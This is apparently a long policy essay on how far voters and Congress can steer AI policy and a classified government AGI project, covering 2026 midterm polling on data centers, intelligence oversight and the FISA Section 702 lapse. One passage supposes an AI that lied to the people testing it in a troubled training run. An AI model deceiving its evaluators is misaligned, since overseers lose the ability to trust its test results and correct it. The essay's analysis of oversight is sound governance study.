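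In July the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and fewer than 4 percent named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Voters would also have had trouble choosing a party based on its AI policies. When asked whose AI policies they agreed with, 22 percent of adults said the Democrats', 23 percent said the Republicans' and 51 percent said neither. No more than 33 percent said neither on any of the other 11 issues.

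Opinions about data centers were much stronger. In the Echelon Insights poll, 62 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, more than the 57 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. After respondents read six arguments for data centers, opposition fell by only 4 points.

This opposition was partly about location. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that about 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) describes a poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

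By October, campaigns were acting as though the issue could win votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Democratic advertisers spent more on ads about technology and AI than on ads about crime. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Yet in a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than one in 200 said AI or data centers mattered most to their vote.

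### What the exit polls measured

The figures were very different after the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The earlier polls made people choose one or two issues, but exit polls let them call every issue important. In NBC's poll, government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90 percent and the cost of living for 89 percent. A voter could easily call data centers important too without giving them much weight.

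Shortly before the election, the survey firm TrueDot ran a poll, paid for by OpenAI, that tested how much the wording of a question changed the answers. Lundry explains that TrueDot split the sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the random split makes the comparison convincing. Of the whole sample, 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue.

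Even 3 percent of voters could matter in a close race. If a third of them switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centers, that 1 percent of the electorate would move the margin by 2 points. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", won his Senate race by about five points, so on these invented assumptions he would have won without the issue. Data centers may have mattered more in Ohio than nationally, however. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored temporarily banning new ones.

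Commentators interpret the midterm results differently. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, argues that Republican ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so those victories are weak evidence for the effect of any single issue.

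A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centers with those who didn't. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites one such comparison, which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to run such advertisements. Either way, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the issue won many races.

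Lundry's view is more persuasive. He thinks voters were mainly angry about the cost of living, and that data centers were a visible part of it. In TrueDot's poll, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, while 15 percent named harm from AI. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

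Industry money achieved less than it might have on a quieter issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. The largest, Leading the Future, had claimed an early success in the March primaries by spending heavily on candidates who were already likely to win. In November it lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. Culpepper's theory predicts this pattern once voters start paying attention, but the swing to the Democrats makes the election a weak test of the theory.

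### Local votes on data centers

Voters' opinions had much more direct effects in local ballot measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 measures and found that voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of them. On Lundry's longer list, voters favored limits in 46 of 47. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters overturned four city council decisions to open land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

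Lundry sorted the measures by what they asked. The table leaves out one that set financial conditions for tax breaks.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
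| General rules for approving development | 5 | 51% |

People voted most strongly against things they could picture. The general rules never mentioned data centers, and one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the restrictive side's only defeat. About three-quarters of the town's 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. There were only five such measures, so local circumstances could explain much of the difference. But governments control most technical programs through procedural rules, which voters supported much less enthusiastically.

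The measures could slow AI development by limiting where companies can build data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected temporary halts that could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. None of the measures regulated how companies train or test AI models, so a company that found another site could train the same model there.

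### Exceptions to the pattern

These cases suggest that public pressure affects the visible, local and costly parts of a program before it affects the technical design. But even visible, local parts do not always change under pressure. In December 1982 about 30,000 women surrounded Greenham Common, a British air base due to receive American nuclear cruise missiles. Many Britons opposed the missiles, and the Labour Party promised to keep them out. The Conservatives won a landslide in June 1983, and the first missiles arrived that November. As in the American election a year later, voters had other reasons to prefer the governing party, and the opposition was divided.

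Costs and dangers also don't have to be local to become an election issue. The Swedish bomb would have affected the whole country, and the defense budgets that Bartels and Wlezien studied were national. In both cases, voters could follow the broad choice in the news.

A technical design can become a public issue if someone can describe it in a sentence. In June 1977 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States was preparing to build a neutron bomb, which would kill more people with radiation and damage fewer buildings than an ordinary nuclear weapon used for the same purpose. The Army wanted it to stop Soviet tanks, but critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. After protests in Europe and hesitation by allied governments, Carter postponed production in April 1978. Reagan won the 1980 election and ordered production to begin in 1981.

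Passengers had a more lasting effect on the design of airport body scanners. In 2010 many objected when they learned that the machines showed security officers detailed images of their naked bodies. Although the scanners were part of a technical security program, passengers didn't need expertise to understand the problem. Congress required new software that displayed a generic outline instead, and by mid-2013 the government had removed the scanners whose manufacturer could not supply it in time.

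"The AI lied to the people testing it" is just as easy to understand. If test results like those in the troubled AGI training run became public, voters might well demand that the government stop the run. They would find it much harder to form an opinion on where to set the limit for deceptive answers or whether the tests could detect deception at all.

The new Congress may provide a larger exception. Hashim does not think AI decided many votes outside local contests, but he expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. If the law passes, voters will have helped bring about a technical rule even though most of them voted on other issues.

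## Whether Congress watches classified programs on voters' behalf

Voters may not need to know about a classified program if they elect legislators who do. They can judge candidates for Congress on taxes and honesty, and the winners can review classified programs on their behalf. Every democracy relies on some version of this arrangement because none can publish everything its spies and weapons designers do.

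Congressional oversight of classified programs works only if the same members can find out what a program is doing, know enough to judge it, have the power to change it, and have a reason to make the effort. If only senators with no say over a program's funding have read its files, they can't stop it, and the senators who control the money won't know that it needs stopping.

### Which members learn the secrets

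For the CIA's first quarter-century, a few senior members of Congress supervised it informally and asked very little. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that he would rather not know some things.

Congress began overseeing intelligence agencies more closely after December 1974, when *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders and an FBI campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

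By law, the president must now keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. The president must approve any covert action abroad in writing and normally tell both committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. The Pentagon reports its most tightly restricted programs to the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees instead. For a few of these programs, the defense secretary can limit the report to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

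Some members of Congress do have access to classified programs, but most voters didn't elect them. The House Intelligence Committee has about 25 members, so roughly 94 percent of districts have no representative on it. Voters in those districts depend on other districts' representatives to watch the programs, and can't vote them out if they don't.

A briefing may also be of little use to the member who receives it. In July 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the NSA's monitoring of Americans without warrants. Secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter, he told Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy, and the program continued.

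### Patrols and alarms

Congress usually learns about an agency's mistakes from the people they affect. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of supervising agencies to police patrols and fire alarms. A committee on patrol examines a selection of an agency's activities for signs of trouble. In an alarm system, Congress gives citizens, companies and advocacy groups the means to learn what an agency is doing and to complain, and members respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols spend time on decisions nobody objects to, while acting on a complaint earns a constituent's gratitude.

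Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 20 of them harmful, and a committee has time to examine 50. If it picks them at random, it will find one harmful decision on average. If people complain about half of the harmful decisions and 40 of the harmless ones, the committee can examine all 50 complaints and find ten. If the program is classified, the complaints stop, and the committee again finds only one on average.

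People harmed by a classified program rarely complain because they don't know it harmed them. Those who suspect it may be unable to prove it. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a case that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government had monitored them.

Since 1998, a law has let intelligence employees take urgent complaints to the committees through an inspector general. In August 2019, a CIA officer used this route to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate a political rival. The acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed, and the House impeached Trump that December. An employee who thinks a safety test is badly designed would find it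 much harder to persuade legislators, because the problem is harder to understand than the phone call was.

If outside complaints about classified programs are rare, the committees would have to review those programs on their own initiative more than other committees review theirs. Amy Zegart and Julie Quinn argued in *Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2010) that Congress does little to oversee intelligence, either on its own initiative or in response to complaints, because neither wins votes.

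In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart counted the hearings of 15 House and Senate committees in five of the years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked last in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year between 1985 and 2005, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce.

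These counts are a crude measure of oversight. The Commerce Committee handles bills on everything from fisheries to airlines, so it would have more bills than the intelligence committee no matter how hard the intelligence committee worked. The figures also leave out private calls between staff and agencies. Zegart notes that an official may drop a bad idea for fear of a future hearing, which looks like no oversight from outside. Her interviews, of which there were more than 80, are better evidence, since nearly all the legislators, staff and intelligence officials she spoke to thought oversight was poor and getting worse.

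### Why few members become experts

No district has the kind of stake in intelligence that Iowa's districts have in farming. A legislator from Iowa has to understand farming to keep the seat, and farm groups will supply information for free. The makers of the F-22 could lobby for it openly, but a company that builds a secret satellite can't publicize it, and neither can the local representative. According to Zegart, only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of armed services committee members had military experience.

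New members could learn on the job, but Congress limited how long they could stay. The House allowed four terms on its intelligence committee, and the Senate allowed eight years until it dropped the limit in 2005. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, said learning the basics took half that time. Zegart compared how many members had served on a committee for at least ten years between 1975 and 2008.

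| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

The limits were officially meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart doubts this, because Congress never applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees. She thinks members wanted to be able to move on to committees that could do more for their districts. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that no member ever got a road paved by serving on the intelligence committee, and called such service "an act of patriotism".

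Staff could make up for members' inexperience, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff fell from 40 to 34 between 1977 and 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's grew by 59 percent. For decades the intelligence agencies also kept out the Government Accountability Office, which audits the rest of the government for Congress. In 2010 Congress let the Director of National Intelligence decide what role the office should have.

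The intelligence committees also have limited power over money. They recommend what to spend, but the appropriations committees provide the funds. In 2009, the responsible Senate subcommittee had seven professional staff for a defense budget of $636 billion. Its members usually spent about 20 minutes on the whole intelligence budget, according to Kit Bond, then the senior Republican on the intelligence committee. An agency that loses an argument with the intelligence committee can appeal to the appropriators, and few other members of Congress will hear of it.

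Rockefeller made one such dispute public in 2004. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel a secret satellite program, but the appropriators kept funding it. The program's cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The committee's members had access to the facts, enough knowledge to judge them and a motive to act, and lacked only the power to end the program.

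After the September 11 attacks, a national commission urged Congress to give the intelligence committees control of intelligence funding, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 73 votes to 24. Every member of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted against it except Mike DeWine, who also sat on the intelligence committee.

Zegart's figures end around 2009. Some details have changed since, but members of Congress still have the same incentives because voters can't see their oversight work. Zegart thinks less secrecy toward Congress would not solve the problem by itself, since members who don't understand a program won't know what to ask.

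### When members do investigate

Zegart expected little improvement when the Democrats replaced the Republicans, because members of both parties have the same reasons to neglect intelligence. But an opposition party has an added reason to investigate a president, because a scandal may help it win the next election.

Evidence is mixed on whether Congress investigates more under divided government. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that from 1946 to 1990 Congress held about as many major investigations when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. In *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used more detailed data and found that divided government led to more frequent and more intensive investigations, though the size of the effect depended on the period and on how united the parties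 were.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's delayed report on the Bush administration's use of Iraq intelligence fits the newer finding, since it came out only after Democrats had won the Senate. The opposition is less useful when both parties share responsibility for a program, as they do for the Maven targeting system. Investigating a scandal also differs from routine monitoring, and a new majority may examine an old failure in great detail without ever asking about a program that seems to be working.

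Some members oversee classified programs with little hope of winning votes for it. In 2009 the Senate committee began to study how the CIA had treated terrorism suspects in secret prisons. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of documents. The chair, Dianne Feinstein, then fought President Obama, a fellow Democrat, over how much the committee could publish. A count of hearings captures very little of this kind of oversight. The public got a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. By then, three presidential elections had taken place since the CIA's program began, and almost six years had passed since Obama ended it.

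Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had the access, expertise and motive to alert voters to the NSA's phone records program while it was running, but he could only hint at it. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so without revealing the program. Voters learned about it three months later from Edward Snowden.

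### A surveillance law with an expiry date

Congress can make itself revisit classified programs by writing laws that expire. If a president supports a permanent program, opponents need a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it over a veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the program's legal authority is about to expire, 218 representatives can end it by voting against renewal, and 41 senators can usually block the renewal bill.

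Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The government had 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with these targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant.

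The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant. In April 2024, an amendment to require one failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for two years, with 147 House Democrats (71 percent) voting in favor, and made more than 50 changes to it, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats.

In one change, Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though the FBI had begun tightening its own rules before Congress acted. Searches rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase.

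When the law next came up for renewal, Congress let it lapse. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, 2026, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). Six days later the House rejected an extension by 218 to 198. Only seven Democrats voted for it, and 19 Republicans voted against it (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). The authority expired for the first time on June 12.

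Democratic support for the surveillance program collapsed even though the program had hardly changed since 147 Democrats voted for it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Members could judge the person who would run the program more easily than the program itself, much as voters do when they choose a president.

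Fear of voters probably had little to do with it. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that most Americans don't discuss surveillance law over dinner, and that it last received wide public attention in 2013.

Collection under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can continue until March 17, 2027, nine months after Congress let the law lapse. The secret surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

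The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the government to publish the March order, but it still had not published it by late June, after both houses had voted. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. An expiry date forces members to vote, but a determined president may look for another legal basis for the same work.

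The November election changed what a renewal is likely to contain. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to renew Section 702 before the new members arrive. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) quotes him as saying that if they wait, "it's going to be a very different 702." Demand Progress attacks him for seeking an early renewal in *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump's Surveillance Agenda* (2026), but agrees with his forecast and expects Democrats and pro-privacy Republicans to have more leverage over the law next year. Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

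This is good evidence that an election can influence a secret program while it is running. Hardly anyone can have voted in November with Section 702 in mind, but voters changed the majority for other reasons, and that made a warrant requirement more likely.

They may still lose that influence, because the old Congress sits until January. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of November 18, the bill's negotiators had not decided whether to include it. If the outgoing members renew the law for several years without changes, the new majority will have to get any reform past Trump's veto or wait until the law next expires.

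### A committee on automated AI research

When Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs, who decide what to investigate and can usually subpoena witnesses and documents. Senate Democrats are debating how to set limits on AI quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee to do so (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

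In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a single committee with members from both houses. It would deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI. The two houses can create such a committee without the president's signature. Its powers would depend on the resolution that set it up.

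If the resolution gave the committee subpoena power, the committee could demand that private companies hand over test results, internal messages and records of how much research AI was doing. A company can argue that a demand is too broad, but it can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal discussions confidential.

Government officials are much harder to compel. If one defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case to the Justice Department, but the department answers to the president and has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had lost an election and left office. Cutting a program's budget would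 be a stronger threat, but the new committee would have to persuade the appropriators to do it.

Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, had nearly all the advantages that the intelligence committees lack. It could write laws as well as hold hearings, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it fully informed. Some members served for decades and became experts.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mostly used their power to push for a larger nuclear program. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The joint committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, privately pressed President Truman to build it. The public learned of the argument partly by accident, when a committee member, Senator Edwin Johnson, talked about the bomb on television. Truman approved the work in January 1950, before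 voters could weigh in. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Members of an AI committee who believed the country had to beat China might behave the same way, however well they understood the technology.

How much the committee could tell voters would depend on who did the research. Companies' secrets are not classified, so the committee could question executives in public and publish most of what it found. If the government took over the work and classified it, the committee might learn just as much but be able to disclose very little.

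The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which gives them a way to tell voters about classified programs. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Few members have done the same, since colleagues can punish a member who reveals secrets and agencies may stop sharing information.

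The Senate Intelligence Committee has a formal procedure for publishing classified information. After the committee votes to publish, the president has five days to object, and the full Senate then decides. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. Senators who did so would share the blame for any harm that followed, but voters could not blame them for keeping a secret that voters never learned.

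## Which decisions in a government AGI project elections could steer

Voters would have far more influence over some decisions in a government AGI project than others. For example, they could probably help decide whether a data center was built near their homes, but would find it much harder to influence what the AI trained there learned to do.

Suppose the president and Congress have announced the project and published its total budget, but nearly all the technical work is classified. The table applies the five conditions for steering to nine decisions. Each entry is a rough judgment of how likely a condition is to hold, given that the conditions to its left hold and nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

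| Decision | Voters learn of it in time | They blame someone on the ballot | Enough care to switch | Officials foresee this | Officials can still change it | Likely effect of elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and funding | Likely | Likely | Possible | Likely | Likely, every year | Steering |
| Choosing its head | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | A little steering |
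| Siting data centers | Likely | Likely | Likely, nearby | Likely | Likely, until construction | Steering |
| Pace | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Steering, perhaps the wrong way |
| Safety evidence required | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely for rules, unlikely for a run | Very little |
| Whose instructions the system obeys | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely only early on | Very little |
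| Military and police use | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely for most uses | Some steering |
| Disclosing accidents | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Punishing, which encourages hiding |
| Handing power to a successor | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely, if others can enforce the result | Steering, unless the incumbent resists |

### What voters could reach

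The project would be hard to fund in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power (*Situational Awareness*, "IV. The Project"). The Army could hide the Manhattan Project's $2 billion in its budget, but a trillion dollars is roughly what the Pentagon spends in a year.

A president might be able to start the project without a vote in Congress, though. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry toward national defense. Read literally, it seems to let the president control who gets the chips for large training runs and make AI companies accept government contracts. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

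Voters also need candidates who disagree about the project. If both parties nominate supporters of a government project, an election can't do much to stop it. The agreement between Sanders and Trump on public ownership suggests this could happen.

Voters would probably know who ran the project. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, so that Congress knows more about it than it did about the Manhattan Project. But if a confirmed head resigned, the president could usually fill the post with an acting official for 210 days, which might cover every important decision in a fast project.

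Voters would have less power over the project's data centers than they had over private ones in 2026, because local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land. Members of Congress could still object on voters' behalf. Their objections might get the computers moved without changing their use, as happened with Nixon's missile interceptors.

Elections could influence the safety evidence mainly through the rules for reviewing it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the technical team present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is acceptably safe, before the project trains a model, refines it, uses it internally, or gives it access to more systems or data. A board of experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board its powers by law, so candidates could argue about those powers even if the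 evidence stayed secret.

One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. If a five-member AGI board had two members from the opposition and needed four votes to proceed, the president's party couldn't approve a risky run alone. Voters whose party lost the last election would then have some protection, even though they knew nothing about the run.

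Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any researcher could order an immediate halt to the training run from the opening example. Concerns that looked credible would reach the board within hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government afraid of losing a race might weaken the safety standard instead of pausing.

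### Whose orders the system follows

AI developers write a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how a system should behave and whose orders take priority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever has final authority over this document would by default control the system and any later systems it built.

A candidate could promise that the system would put the law above any official's orders. Voters would easily understand this promise, but they couldn't check whether it was kept if the system's specification was secret. Even publishing the specification would not prove that the system followed it.

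*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so similar controls might not check the president's use of the technology.

Government ownership could also make disputes over military use harder for voters to see. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation in early 2026 between the Department of War and Anthropic over military use of AI, which brought the question of state control into public view. If the government owned the laboratory, a similar dispute might be between two officials with security clearances. Voters would be more likely to notice police use of AI, because people would encounter it in their own towns and defendants could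 ask in court how the police found the evidence.

### Why officials might hide an accident

Fear of voters could make officials less open about accidents. Suppose the governing party would lose 10 points if it admitted an accident and 20 if a leak showed that officials had hidden it. The party does better by hiding the accident if the chance of a leak before the election is below 50 percent.

Inspectors could report what officials preferred to hide, but perhaps not soon enough. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general might have authority to investigate the project if it were a defense contract. The findings go to Congress twice a year, and a version without sensitive material must be published within 60 days. An accident just after one report might therefore take about eight months to become public.

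### A project that fits between two elections

Suppose President Trump starts a project in March 2027, and the team makes its main choices by the end of December. These include the system's specification, its safety thresholds and its first military uses. No federal election falls in those ten months.

Voters would still have some influence through the Congress they elected in November 2026, which could attach conditions to the project's money. But the next federal budget year begins on October 1, so unless the president needed new money sooner, seven of the ten months could pass before Congress had to act on the annual budget.

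The next federal elections are on November 7, 2028, more than ten months after the last of these choices. Trump can't run again, so voters who disliked the project could punish only his party. Its presidential nominee might have opposed the project or never known the details.

Even if voters elected a critic of the project, the outgoing administration would control it until January 20, 2029, 74 days after the election. If that administration began a three-month training run the day after the election, the new president could stop it only in its last few weeks.

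Aschenbrenner forecasts a slightly slower schedule, with a government project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones) under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. On this schedule, the 2028 presidential election would come near the start of the most dangerous period, and voters would be choosing who would command the project through it.

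Voters' choice of leaders could matter a great deal even if they knew nothing about the decisions those leaders would face. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. In a fast project, elections would therefore influence the outcome mainly by affecting who holds those positions.

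A project that ran from 2027 to 2037 would pass through five federal elections, three of them presidential. Trump would have at least one successor before it ended. Voters could see whether the project kept its earlier promises, and Congress would have to approve its funding about ten times.

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, shows that Congress can stop a slow technical project. By 1993, its estimated cost had more than doubled to over $10 billion. After an election that brought more than 100 new members into the House, Congress canceled it, although the government had already spent about $2 billion and dug miles of tunnel. The new members could understand the project's cost, even though most voters had not studied particle physics.

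A classified AGI project would be harder to judge than the accelerator, which was public. Canceling the accelerator left behind an unfinished tunnel, whereas canceling an AGI project would not erase what researchers had learned. More elections also give voters more chances to elect someone less careful, so a ten-year project might gain good safety rules under one president and lose them under the next.

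### Choices that a later government cannot undo

An election can prevent harm only if some of the harm still lies ahead. Let *q* be the chance that voters elect a government that would reverse a bad decision, and *c* the share of the harm that this government could still prevent. The election then prevents, on average, a share of the harm equal to:

*q* × *c*

Suppose voters have a 40 percent chance of electing a government that would cancel a wasteful data center program, and half of the money would still be unspent at that point. The election would then prevent 20 percent of the waste on average. If a foreign government has already stolen the trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), an election can undo almost none of the harm, so *c* is close to zero.

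Some decisions become harder to reverse over time. A new president could withdraw an AI system from military planning after a month of use, but after five years the armed forces might have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project's board require a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test, and a supermajority for those that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause.

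The most serious irreversible choice would be for an incumbent to use the system to avoid being voted out at the next election. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate propaganda, policing, intelligence analysis and military work, which might make a coup easier. But an incumbent might not need a coup, because the same system could find damaging information about opponents or help officials invent legal reasons to reject votes.

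Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to an incumbent who has a 30 percent chance of winning a fair election. Misusing the system would raise the chance of staying in power to 90 percent if nobody exposed it. If somebody did, the incumbent would lose office and suffer a further loss of 50. Misuse has a higher expected value than running fairly if the chance of exposure is below 43 percent. For an incumbent with a 70 percent chance of winning fairly, that threshold falls to 14 percent.

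Leaders who expect to lose therefore have the most to gain from cheating, so the threat of defeat can make this danger worse. Preventing cheating has always depended partly on the risk that someone involved will expose it. If cheating requires 100 helpers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 63 percent, which is enough to deter both incumbents. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent, which is too low to deter either of them.

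A system that refused to interfere with elections would replace some of that lost protection, unless the incumbent could order someone to retrain it. The decision about whose instructions the system obeys may therefore determine whether voters can judge the project's other decisions.

### When voters reward speed or caution

No study has tested how elections would affect the pace of a government AGI project, but Di Lonardo and Dragu's model of counterterrorism suggests how they could distort it. Voters would see whether their country was ahead and whether there had been a serious accident, but not most of the work behind either result. An official would then have a reason to give extra weight to whichever result would affect more votes.

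Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of China taking the lead by 3. If an accident would do 100 units of harm and losing the lead would do 50, testing prevents 2 units of expected harm and adds 1.5. A president who cared only about the public would run the tests.

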